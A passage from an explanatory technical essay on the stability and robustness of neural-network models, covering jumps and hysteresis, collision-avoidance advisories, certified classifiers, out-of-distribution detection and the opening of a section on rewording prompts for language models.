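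With hysteresis, the network also needs the valve's previous state as an input, because pressure alone does not determine the flow. Between 9.3 and 10 bar, the flow is 0 if the valve has not opened yet and 10 L/s if it has opened and not yet closed. A network that receives only the pressure, and whose training data contain both situations equally often, will learn to predict about 5 L/s there. VerticalCAS receives the advisory already in force, and ACAS Xu has separate networks for each previous advisory, so both can treat a reversal differently from a first advisory.

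Hysteresis delays the switch. The valve keeps releasing fluid below 10 bar, and the collision-avoidance software keeps an advisory for a while after another has become better. If the difference between two scores changes by 0.02 per second, a margin of 0.1 delays the switch by five seconds. That delay matters little when the aircraft are a minute from their closest point, but it takes up a quarter of the remaining time when they are 20 seconds from it.

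## How can an expected jump be told from a faulty one?

A network that copies the relief valve perfectly fails the δ–ε test at 10 bar, and so does a network with a fault there. To tell them apart, an engineer has to compare the model's jump with the jump in the process. A continuous network never matches a jump exactly, so the engineer also needs to know which differences are normal.

### What a continuous network does near a jump

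A continuous network turns a jump into a steep ramp. In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021), Florence, Lynch and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on a function with one input and one jump. Between the nearest training points on either side of the jump, the output took every intermediate value. If the data points nearest to the valve's threshold are at 9.9 and 10.1 bar, a network can fit all the data with a ramp 0.2 bar wide. It can also fit them with a narrower ramp anywhere in that gap, which puts the boundary up to 0.1 bar from its true position.

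The output can also overshoot near a jump. The classical example is a Fourier series, which approximates a function by adding up waves. For a step from −1 to 1, the sum peaks near 1.179 however many waves it contains, according to *On the Gibbs–Wilbraham Phenomenon for Sampling and Interpolatory Series* (2019). An overshoot of that proportion would give the valve a flow of 10.9 L/s just above 10 bar and −0.9 L/s just below. Networks do not always overshoot, but *Robust Deep FOSLS for Transmission Problems* (2026) describes a similar effect in networks that have to learn where a jump is, and *SUPN* (2025) reports narrow spikes beside step functions. The spikes fell between the training points, so only a finer test grid revealed them, and they hardly changed the average squared error.

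Training itself can produce values that the process never takes. Suppose that, for the same pressure reading, half of the training examples have a flow of 0 and half have a flow of 10. The mean squared error of a prediction p is

½(p − 0)² + ½(p − 10)²

When the examples split evenly between flows of 0 and 10 L/s, the mean squared error of a prediction p has the derivative 2p − 10, which is zero at p = 5. The error is 25 there, compared with 50 at p = 0 or p = 10, so training moves the prediction to 5 L/s. If a share q of the examples have a flow of 10, the best prediction is 10q. Sensor noise mixes the two flows near 10 bar, so it produces a ramp in the best prediction even with unlimited data. With the mean absolute error instead, every prediction from 0 to 10 is equally good when the examples split evenly, and the best prediction is 10 once more than half of them have that value.

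### Evidence from physics with moving jumps

Neural operators are networks whose inputs and outputs are whole functions, such as the pressure along a pipe now and a second later. *Nonlinear Reconstruction for Operator Learning of PDEs with Discontinuities* (Lanthaler, Hadorn and colleagues, 2022) tests them on equations whose solutions contain jumps. DeepONet adds up a fixed set of p learned curves, and the input determines only how much of each to add. The paper proves that, for a box-shaped wave moving along a line, DeepONet's error cannot shrink faster than 1/p. Shift-DeepONet also lets the input shift and stretch the curves, and the Fourier Neural Operator (FNO) combines wave components with nonlinear steps. Both can reach the same accuracy as DeepONet with much smaller networks. The table shows the median relative error on 128 test cases.

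| Problem | DeepONet | Shift-DeepONet | FNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling box-shaped wave | 7.95% | 2.76% | 0.71% |
| Smooth waves that steepen into shocks | 28.5% | 7.83% | 1.57% |
| Shock tube | 4.22% | 2.76% | 1.56% |
| Two-dimensional gas flow | 0.89% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

These averages do not show where the errors are. If a model reproduces a box 0.175 wide but shifts it by a distance s, it is wrong by the full height of the box over a strip of width s at each edge, and the relative error is 2s/0.175. An error of 0.71 per cent would then correspond to a shift of about one point on the 2,048-point grid, and 7.95 per cent to about 14 points.

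Some newer studies measure the position of the shock directly. *Shock-Centered Low-Rank Structure and Neural-Operator Representation of Rarefied Micro-Nozzle Flows* (2026), on gas flowing through tiny nozzles, locates the shock where the velocity changes fastest. Displacement of the shock was the main source of error, and giving the network coordinates centred on the shock removed it. *Shock-Aware Physics-Guided Fusion-DeepONet Operator for Rarefied Micro-Nozzle Flows* (2025) uses similar coordinates and reports that the remaining error lies in a thin band across the shock and at the outlet.

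Physics-informed networks, which train on the governing equation, have the same difficulty. *A Gaussian-based spatially weighted loss formulation for Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Shocks* (2026) changed the training loss, which lowered the relative error from 9.1 to 3.7 per cent, but the largest single error fell only from about 1.5 to about 1. *A Systematic Analysis of Automatic Differentiation versus Discretization-based Constraints* (2026) extended training to 50,000 epochs, and the shocks were still smeared.

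Networks that take a label for each side of a jump work well when the jump's position is known, as at a boundary between materials. *φ-DeepONet* (Roy, Roy and Castonguay, 2026) presents an operator for such boundaries. *Smooth Piecewise Cutting for Neural Operator to Handle Discontinuities and Sharp Transitions* (Dang, Schmidt and Hesser, 2026) extends the idea to jumps that move. One network predicts where the jumps are for a given input, and another learns the smooth pieces between them. The method was more accurate than existing operators on the paper's test problems and needed fewer weights. Its output can have a true jump, but an error in the first network still puts that jump in the wrong place.

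### Choosing between separate actions

In behavioural cloning, a network learns to copy a demonstrator's actions, for example to control a robot. The correct action can jump, since a robot facing an obstacle can pass on the left or the right but not in between. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) shows the effect of averaging such options in a simulation where policies learned from rewards instead of demonstrations. Halfway between two equally good goals, a policy that could represent only one preferred action barely moved.

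Florence and colleagues compared networks that output an action directly with implicit models, which assign a number, the energy, to each pair of situation and action. A search then returns the action with the lowest energy. The energy changes continuously with the situation, but the lowest-energy action can jump, as a classifier's label does. When a real robot had to push a block into a fixture with a tolerance of 1 mm, the implicit model succeeded 83.3 per cent of the time and the direct one 6.7 per cent. In a simulated task where the demonstrator switched abruptly from one goal to another, the implicit model kept a 95 per cent success rate with up to 16 dimensions of movement, and the direct one with up to 8.

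Later results suggest that averaging is seldom the main problem on standard benchmarks. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared direct regression with flow models, which turn random noise into an action in several steps, using the same network designs for both on 28 benchmarks. The flow models were more than 5 per cent better on only a handful, mostly tasks that need high precision. Averaging 64 sampled actions lowered the flow model's success rate only slightly, from 80 to 76 per cent in the hardest of three tasks. Averaging should have done much more harm if the samples had been split between separate actions. Demonstrations are sparse, so conflicting actions rarely occur in nearly identical situations, and both kinds of model can learn a steep switch from one action to another.

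Averaging fails when the same observation allows several distinct actions. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, tested regression on four simulated navigation tasks with 2 to 16 valid routes. Regression predicted an average route and never succeeded. It also scored 0 per cent on a task where a surgical robot could grasp tissue in two ways, while a model that had collapsed to one of the two grasps during training succeeded 85 per cent of the time. On the standard simulated benchmarks, Datres and colleagues estimated only 1.0 to 1.2 distinct actions per situation, which fits the results of Pan and colleagues.

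They also proved that a model that turns noise into actions needs a large Lipschitz constant to give many well-separated actions a fair probability. In the tasks with 2 and 4 routes, the model switched steeply between routes and succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time. In the tasks with 16 routes, the switches were gentler, about half of the points between two routes produced an invalid route, and the model succeeded 47 and 41 per cent of the time. More routes also make a task harder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of steepness. Still, a general limit on steepness could make a policy like this less safe.

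### Four questions about a jump

When the output changes by ε or more within δ, an engineer can ask four questions:

1. Does the process have a documented jump here?
2. Is the model's jump in the same place?
3. Do its size and direction match?
4. Does the model also jump where the process does not?

The document can be a data sheet, a physical law, a statute or a table of advisories. It should exist before the test, because people can usually think of a reason for a failure afterwards. If there is no document, the engineer can measure or simulate the process on both sides of the jump. Dang and colleagues find jumps in simulated data by looking for peaks in the derivative. They warn that a coarse simulation smears a jump into a ramp, so the lack of a sharp peak in its data doesn't show that the process is continuous.

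Repeating a measurement at the same input distinguishes a jump from an ambiguous input. If the answer is always 0 at 9.99 bar and always 10 at 10.01 bar, the process jumps. If both answers occur at the same pressure, the model lacks an input, such as the valve's previous state, or more than one answer is valid. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, 2026) applies this to robots by asking the demonstrator for several actions from the same observation.

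The engineer can find the model's boundary by searching for the pressure at which the predicted flow passes 5 L/s. If the search starts with runs at 9 and 11 bar and halves the interval each time, eleven more runs locate a crossing to within 0.001 bar. A model that crosses at 10.3 bar is faulty even if its jump has the right height. With several inputs the boundary is a surface, and the engineer has to repeat the search along many lines that cross it.

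The size of the jump is the difference between the outputs on either side of the ramp, and overshoot counts as an error in size. The direction of the jump matters as much as its size. The output of the network with two ReLU units rises from 0 to 1 as the other aircraft goes from below to above. This is correct if the output is the score for "descend". If it is the score for "climb", the jump has the right place and size but the wrong direction, and the model sends the aircraft towards the other one.

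The engineer searches the rest of the operating domain for jumps, using a grid finer than the training data because spikes can occur between training points. A jump without a counterpart in the process should be treated as a fault until someone finds its cause. The engineer should also check that the model reproduces every documented jump, because a stability test cannot reveal a missing one.

### Writing the requirement

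A requirement for a process with a jump needs a separate tolerance on each side, a limit on how far the model's boundary may be from the true one, and a narrow band where either side's answer is acceptable. For example, if the valve's pressure sensor is accurate to 0.02 bar and the model's whole ramp must lie within 0.01 bar of the 10 bar threshold, the model can give the wrong side's answer only when the true pressure is within 0.03 bar of the threshold.

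| True pressure | Accepted output | Largest output change from sensor error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9.97 bar | 0 to 0.1 L/s | 0.05 L/s |
| 9.97 to 10.03 bar | 0 to 0.1 L/s or 9.5 to 10.5 L/s | No limit |
| Above 10.03 bar | 9.5 to 10.5 L/s | 0.3 L/s |

The tolerance is tighter below the threshold because a small predicted flow through a closed valve might trigger a false leak alarm.

A continuous network still breaks this requirement inside the band, because its output must pass through the values between 0.1 and 9.5 L/s. Engineers can add code that replaces each output in that gap with 0 or 10, whichever is nearer. They can also use a network that outputs a label for each side, or accept intermediate values inside the ramp if the receiving system can handle them.

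For the collision-avoidance model, the band would lie around equal altitude. Within it, either "climb" or "descend" would be acceptable, but "clear of conflict" would still be an error.

A band that is too wide hides real faults. With a band from 9.5 to 10.5 bar, a model that opens the valve at 10.45 bar would pass, although at 10.4 bar it would predict no flow while the real valve releases 10 L/s. That band covers only 5 per cent of a 20 bar range, but the pressure in a tank that needs a relief valve may be in it during the most critical minutes. For collision avoidance, a band of 25 feet on either side of equal altitude covers 1.7 per cent of the altitude range, while one of 300 feet on either side covers 20 per cent, including many of the encounters where a wrong advisory is most dangerous.

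The width of a band should therefore be based on the sensor's accuracy and the tolerance on the boundary's position. A team that draws a band around each failed test can make any model pass. Bands also add up across inputs, so if five inputs each have a band that covers 5 per cent of their range, 23 per cent of the domain lies in at least one band. Engineers should report results inside the bands separately and state how often the system operates there.

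### Classes with a gap between them

A predicted label has no finite Lipschitz constant, so *The Price of Robustness* (2026) measures a classifier's stability by the distance from inputs to the nearest decision boundary. The separation between classes limits how large that distance can be. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures that separation as the smallest distance, in the maximum norm, between two training images with different labels.

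| Dataset | Usual δ in attacks | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet, photographs | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 images, two of which are copies of the same picture with different labels. The ImageNet figure leaves out a few duplicates and noisy images.

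If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and also keep its label for every change smaller than r. Yang and colleagues proved this by constructing one. For each class i, it computes

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and reports the class with the smallest value. For a member of class A, the value for A is 0 and the value for every other class is at least 2. Moving the input by less than r changes each value by less than 1, so the value for A stays below 1 and the others stay above 1.

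This gives a test for whether a label change is legitimate. If the classes are more than 2δ apart, no true boundary has to lie within δ of an example, so a label change within that distance is a fault. If some examples with different labels are closer than 2δ, as with the valve, no classifier can be right on all of them and also stable within δ. The measured distance applies only to the images in the dataset, and more data could reduce it, for example by adding ambiguous images.

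Adversarially trained networks fall well short of this ideal classifier. Yang and colleagues conclude that these networks lose accuracy because of the training methods, not the data. Some methods do not make the network smooth enough around the examples, and others produce networks that do much better on the training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap between training and new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds that robust classifiers generalise poorly, and stresses the role of the amount of training data.

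### Models that abstain near a boundary

Instead of allowing either answer near a boundary, engineers can have the model give none. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, added an extra label that means "no answer". Each score i has a known upper limit Kᵢ on its Lipschitz constant. If class j has the highest score, the model computes

t = the largest value of (score of i) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)δ over all other classes i

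and reports j only if its score is above t. Suppose that the two highest scores are 3.0 and 2.0, both limits are 2 and δ is 0.1. Then t = 2.0 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.4, and the model answers. If the highest score is 2.3, it abstains.

Whenever the model answers, no change to the input within δ can change the underlying label. Two inputs less than 2δ apart therefore never get different answers, though one may get none. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz limits, notes that such a certificate requires a single run of the network. The table shows the results of Leino and colleagues, with δ in the Euclidean norm. An ordinary network had no certified answers in any of these tests.

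| Dataset and δ | Ordinary network, correct | New network, correct if it never abstained | New network, correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 0.141 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the model thus abstains on 18.6 per cent of the images although its underlying label is correct. These figures have since improved. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that a 2023 network with 236 million weights reached 64.8 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same δ, and that LipNeXt did better.

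A model that always abstains meets the guarantee, so a requirement also has to limit how often the model may abstain. The system also needs a fallback for inputs on which the model abstains. An inspector can look at a photograph that the model could not classify, but a pilot with 20 seconds left needs an advisory. Near equal altitude, where both "climb" and "descend" would work, giving no advisory is worse than giving either one. The software could keep the current advisory there or consult the original table.

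Abstention also does not correct a misplaced boundary, because the model abstains around its own boundary rather than the true one. A classifier trained on bad data might put the valve's threshold at 10.4 bar. It would then abstain near 10.4 bar but still output "closed" at 10.2 bar, with a certificate that the answer is stable.

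## Does a stable model stay reliable outside normal operation?

Stability in normal operation is weak evidence of reliability outside it. Stability tests do not check whether answers are correct, so a collision-avoidance model that always returned "clear of conflict" would pass. Their results also apply only to the inputs tested, which usually come from normal operation.

### Stable answers that are wrong

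*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five things that can happen to a classifier's answer when the input changes but the correct label does not.

| Response | Answer before | Answer after | Does the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained correctness | Right | Right | No |
| Harmful flip | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| Correction | Wrong | Right | Yes |
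| Persistent error | Wrong | Same wrong label | No |
| Changed error | Wrong | Different wrong label | Yes |

The share of labels that change is the sum of the shares of harmful flips, corrections and changed errors. The fall in accuracy is the share of harmful flips minus the share of corrections. Neither figure includes persistent errors.

Suppose that in 100 encounters one model has 60 retained correct answers and 40 persistent errors. Its labels never change, but its accuracy stays at 60 per cent. A second model has 88 retained correct answers, 4 harmful flips, 4 corrections, 3 persistent errors and 1 changed error. Its label changes in 9 encounters, so it looks less stable, but it is right 92 per cent of the time both before and after the change.

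A bad model can therefore still meet a limit on how much accuracy may fall. ISO/IEC's draft on statistical methods counts a system as robust if its performance drop stays below a threshold, and the model with 40 persistent errors passes because its performance does not drop. A robustness requirement should also set a minimum accuracy under the changed conditions.

### Far from the training data

A stability result for one range of inputs also gives little information about how a model behaves far outside it. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. Because the regions are convex, a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. If we multiply an input by larger and larger factors, it therefore passes through some of these regions and then stays in the last one. From there, each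 score changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this argument to prove that the network's confidence approaches 100 per cent in almost every direction. The only condition is that no two classes have exactly the same slopes within a region, which is very unlikely after normal training. With two labels and a gap g between their scores, the usual formula gives the leading label a probability of

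1 / (1 + e^(−g))

If the gap grows by 0.3 per unit of distance, starting from zero, the probability is 57 per cent at a distance of 1, 95 per cent at 10 and 99.99 per cent at 30.

The label also becomes more stable farther from the training data, because the safe distance g/L behind the CLEVER score grows as the gap g between class scores widens. A stability check would therefore rate an input as more stable the farther it lies from the training data.

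A ReLU network's numerical output follows a straight line beyond its last kink. If a predicted cancer death rate slopes downwards there, it will eventually become negative. The slope is constant, so no stability test would detect the problem.

Hein and colleagues measured the effect on image classifiers. A network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs had an average confidence of 95 per cent on its test images, 80 per cent on pictures of house numbers and 83 per cent on random noise. When they searched near the noise images for inputs that maximised confidence, it reached 100 per cent. Multiplying random noise by about 8 typically raised confidence to 99.9 per cent. The theorem does not apply directly to valid images, because pixel values have a fixed range. But when they clipped the enlarged noise to that range, the network still gave 99.9 per cent of the images a confidence above 95 per cent.

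They then trained the network to give every class the same probability on noise images and their surroundings. Confidence on noise fell to 10 per cent, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and confidence on house numbers fell to 26 per cent. The error rate on normal test images did not rise. Confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much like the training images but show other objects, stayed at 76 per cent, so the training helped most with inputs that look nothing like the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) presents a stronger remedy for distant inputs, adding an extra output class and proving that it dominates the original ones far from the data.

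Models do not always fail outside the range of past data, and weather forecasting is a current example. A physics-based forecast solves equations that hold at any temperature, while an AI model learns from a few decades of past weather. *Beyond the record* (2026) describes an earlier assessment of three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, which concluded that such models are structurally limited in extrapolating. The paper points out that the three models gave a single forecast instead of a range of probabilities. It also objects to testing only on events that turned out to be extreme, because even the best possible forecast of the average, if it is 38 °C, will look 4 degrees too low on days that reach 42 °C.

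*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) compared AI models that forecast probabilities with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF. The AI models were better at forecasting extreme heat over land, including record temperatures, in every region and at every lead time. One possible reason is that a record temperature in one place may be ordinary in another, so a global model may already have been trained on similar conditions.

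### What a robustness test needs

A robustness test needs more information than a stability test, and how much depends on the kind of test.

| Test | What it measures | What engineers need besides the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted data | Performance under new conditions against normal ones | Correct answers for both sets of data |
| Corruption test set | Performance on artificially blurred, noisy or darkened copies | Correct answers for the originals, and evidence that the corruption leaves them valid |
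| Adversarial test cases | Performance on inputs that a search has altered | Correct answers for the originals, and a limit within which they stay valid |
| Out-of-distribution detection | How well a detector separates unusual inputs from normal ones | Knowledge of which test inputs are unusual, and a fallback for rejected inputs |

The MLEAP Consortium's report for EASA uses the same measures for robustness as for ordinary performance. These measures compare predictions with the correct answers, and the robustness tests apply them to corrupted data.

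A project for the FAA illustrates the test on shifted data. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. A small network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. The table shows the squared error of networks trained on simulator images from different conditions.

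| Training images | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The morning network's error is 45 times as large at night as in the morning. A stability test on morning images could not have revealed this, because changes as small as sensor noise do not turn a morning image into a night image. Training on all four conditions reduced the night error to 15.7, still almost five times the error for morning images. That network's advantage may come partly from having four times as many training images. The error combines a distance in metres with an angle in degrees, so it does not show which estimate went wrong.

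Corruption test sets take less work to build, since a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog and nobody has to label it again. But a single average over many corruptions can mislead. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test of image classifiers under gradually increasing changes, reports that the ranking of models can change with the strength of the corruption. The ranking also changed across seven levels of contrast on ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark of corrupted photographs. A model that is best in light fog may not be best in thick fog, so engineers should test at the strengths they expect in operation.

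Test sets also become outdated as training data changes. *LAION-C* (2025) notes that the images in older sets differ from those in ImageNet. However, newer vision models train on huge collections of web images, which probably include plenty of blur, fog and snow. Such a model's good score on an older set may therefore reflect performance on familiar data. The paper introduces new artificial distortions to address this.

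### Detecting unusual inputs

If a model cannot give reliable answers under some conditions, the system can try to detect those conditions and use a fallback. An out-of-distribution detector scores each input and rejects those on the wrong side of a threshold. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen normal input scores as more normal than a randomly chosen unusual one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent.

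A detector can have a high AUROC and still accept most of the images it should reject. Hein and colleagues used the confidence of their ordinary CIFAR-10 network to detect house numbers, and the AUROC was 85 per cent. At a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, the detector also accepted 78 per cent of the house numbers. Training on noise images raised the AUROC to 98 per cent and lowered the share of house numbers accepted to 12 per cent.

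False alarms matter too. A detector that accepts 95 per cent of normal inputs raises a false alarm on the other 5 per cent. If the collision-avoidance model reads its sensors once a second, that is about three false alarms a minute. If one reading in 1,000 is truly unusual and the detector catches every such reading, 98 per cent of its alarms are still false.

How well a detector spots unusual inputs depends on how the underlying network was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors with eight sets of unusual images on 56 versions of one network design, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. No detector was best for all networks. Average detection improved with the network's accuracy up to 76.2 per cent, the level of the standard version, and declined slightly above that. Most of the low-accuracy networks had adversarial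 training, so a method that makes a network more stable can come with weaker detection.

Some published results are also too optimistic, because researchers often adjust a detector with examples of unusual inputs and then test it on other images from the same collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested such detectors on collections that had not been used to adjust them. The table shows the average AUROC in per cent.

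| Detector | ImageNet, familiar collection | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, familiar collection | CIFAR-100, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Linear fit to the network's internal features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse than an unadjusted detector on a new collection of images. It had mostly learned to recognise a particular collection rather than unusual images in general. Adjusting one constant on a separate validation set did not inflate the results, so engineers who cannot foresee the unusual inputs should prefer very simple detectors.

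Even if a detector caught every unusual input, the system would still need a fallback. ISO/IEC's draft mentions handing control to an operator as one way to achieve robustness. In the runway system, the network gives no output when a filter rejects an unusual image, but Paul and colleagues rate losing all steering corrections as catastrophic, just like receiving misleading ones. The system uses three cameras, each with its own network, to guard against a fault in one of them, but darkness affects all three at once.

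### Do gains carry over to other conditions?

Training against one kind of change often fails to help with another. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, for example, adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy images but greatly reduced it on images with altered contrast. To compare such effects fairly, researchers have to separate robustness from accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defines two measures for this. Let acc₁ be accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ be accuracy on shifted data.

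effective robustness = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

relative robustness = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Here β is the accuracy on shifted data that ordinary networks with the same standard accuracy typically reach, and f′ is the network f after training for robustness. Effective robustness measures how much better a network does on shifted data than its standard accuracy predicts, and relative robustness measures how much the robustness training improved its accuracy on shifted data.

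Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions to test whether robustness gains on artificial changes predict gains on natural ones, such as ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of photographs. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks.

Adversarial training did help in one natural setting, where networks were scored on their worst answer among neighbouring video frames, which look almost the same to people. On one such set, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 percentage points but a relative robustness of −8.5 points. For example, an ordinary network's accuracy might fall from 75 to 60 per cent and an adversarially trained one's from 58 to 51.5. If ordinary networks that start at 58 typically fall to 44.8, the second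 network does 6.7 points better than expected but 8.5 points worse than the first. Neighbouring frames differ by small changes, so this is close to a stability test, and training for stability would plausibly help more there than on newly collected photographs.

Training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The largest gain on ImageNetV2 came from a network trained with an additional 300 million images, which lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same images showed no gain.

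These results are from 2020, and newer studies are more mixed. *CNS-Bench* reports that training a standard network on half artificial and half real images improved its accuracy on a shifted set of real photographs, with little loss of accuracy on ImageNet. Artificial corruptions can also help choose which images are worth testing physically. For each of 44 classifiers, Wei and colleagues took images that the classifier recognised correctly and made 18 corrupted copies of each. They then ranked the images by the average probability that the classifier gave to the correct label on those copies.

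Under mild conditions, testing the riskiest 20 per cent of the images found 67 per cent of the failures that occurred when a camera photographed the images on a screen, and 45 per cent of those that occurred with printed images. Ranking by confidence on the clean image instead found 58 and 36 per cent, and a random choice would find about 20 per cent. Under the most extreme printed conditions, the risk ranking was hardly better than chance. Artificial corruptions can therefore show which inputs are fragile under similar changes, even if they are a poor guide to which model performs best under new ones.

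### Models that are too stable

Training for stability can also make a model keep its answer when the correct answer changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). For each of 100 test images, a program looked for a similar training image of another digit, shifted or rotated it slightly, and altered the test image to look more like it. No pixel could change by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand.

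Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted an alteration as successful if at least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a new label. By this measure, 37 per cent of the program's images and 88 per cent of the handmade ones were successful. On the program's successful images, an ordinary network's label matched the people's label 51 per cent of the time. The match rate was 16 per cent for a network adversarially trained against changes of up to 0.3.

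They also tested a network with a mathematical proof that, for 87 per cent of the test images, it would return the original label under any change of up to δ = 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 images, the network returned the original label 96 per cent of the time, but its label matched people's answers only 63 per cent of the time. On the handmade images, it matched 12 per cent of the time. The proof was correct, but the requirement was wrong, because a change of up to δ could turn one digit into another.

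Yang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.737 between digits with different labels, which would already have been a warning that regions extending 0.4 from each image can overlap. The true margin is smaller still, because the dataset contains few ambiguous digits. Even with changes of up to 0.3, the program altered people's answers for 21 per cent of the images.

Training with a larger δ made the problem worse. The unwanted stability also extended beyond the training limit, although the protection against attacks did not. A network trained for changes of up to 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on images altered by up to 0.3 in ways that changed their correct label, while a network trained against attacks of up to 0.3 had very little protection at 0.4. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images reduced the unwanted stability, but networks trained for large changes still did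 worse than an ordinary one.

Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because they were the only images for which researchers could then train networks to withstand large changes. A similar problem can arise with photographs, because Euclidean distance does not measure changes in meaning. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by the same Euclidean distance as random noise that people can't see. For the collision-avoidance model, a δ of 300 feet would require the same advisory for an aircraft 150 feet above and one 150 feet below. Basing δ on the altimeter's accuracy of 25 feet largely avoids this.

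### Four models compared

Suppose engineers test four versions of the collision-avoidance model. A version counts as stable if every score changes by less than 0.05 when the altitude reading changes by up to 25 feet, except in a narrow band around equal altitude, where the correct advisory changes abruptly. It counts as robust if it gives the right advisory in at least 950 of 1,000 simulated encounters with a new type of drone.

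| Model | Largest score change | Right advisories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 970 | Stable and robust |
| B | 0.02 | 610 | Stable only |
| C | 0.40 | 960 | Robust only |
| D | 0.40 | 580 | Neither |

Model A meets both requirements, but only for this type of drone and for altitude errors of up to 25 feet. The engineers would still have to test it on forged altitude reports.

The engineers trained Model B on airliners, which climb and descend steadily. The drone moves differently, and the model often gives the same wrong advisory at every reading. The pilot sees a steady "climb" and has no reason to doubt it. The engineers would need to add drone encounters to the training data, or add a detector that recognises them and switches to a fallback, because making the model smoother would not correct the advisory.

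Model C's output changes sharply when the other aircraft is 600 feet above. The change affects only readings within 25 feet of that height, so it barely reduces the number of correct advisories. A pilot in such an encounter may still see the advisory switch back and forth. Hysteresis could stop the switching. The engineers could instead train the model to be smoother, but they would then have to repeat the drone test, because the extra training may lower accuracy.

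Model D has both faults. The engineers should correct the wrong advisories first, since smoothing the scores alone would leave those advisories in place, as in Model B.

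## Does the distinction hold for language models?

The distinction between stability and robustness holds for language models, but engineers cannot apply the δ–ε formula to them directly. A language model answers a prompt by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and adding it to the text. Prompts and answers are not measured in a unit such as feet, so a stability requirement has to be about meaning. Prompts that mean the same thing should get answers that mean the same thing. The same prompt can also get different answers on different runs, so a test has to separate this variation from the effect of rewording.

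### What counts as a small change?

The number of altered words does not measure how much a question's meaning has changed. "Which valves are open?" and "Which valves are not open?" differ by one word but have opposite answers, while translating either question into French changes every word and should leave the answer the same. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) makes the same point about wording, syntax and punctuation.

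A model turns its prompt into long lists of numbers, so engineers could try to measure distance between those lists instead. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that rewrites that kept a text's meaning shifted these numbers strongly, sometimes more than edits that changed the meaning. A δ large enough to cover such rewrites could therefore also cover questions with different answers.

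Researchers list kinds of edits that should preserve meaning. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates such edits, includes typos, plainer wording, reordered clauses, and translation into another language and back. In one of its examples, a model chose the right option, that water changes to a gas as it boils, but after a rewording it chose the wrong one, that liquid water holds its shape. Another language model had judged the two versions equivalent.

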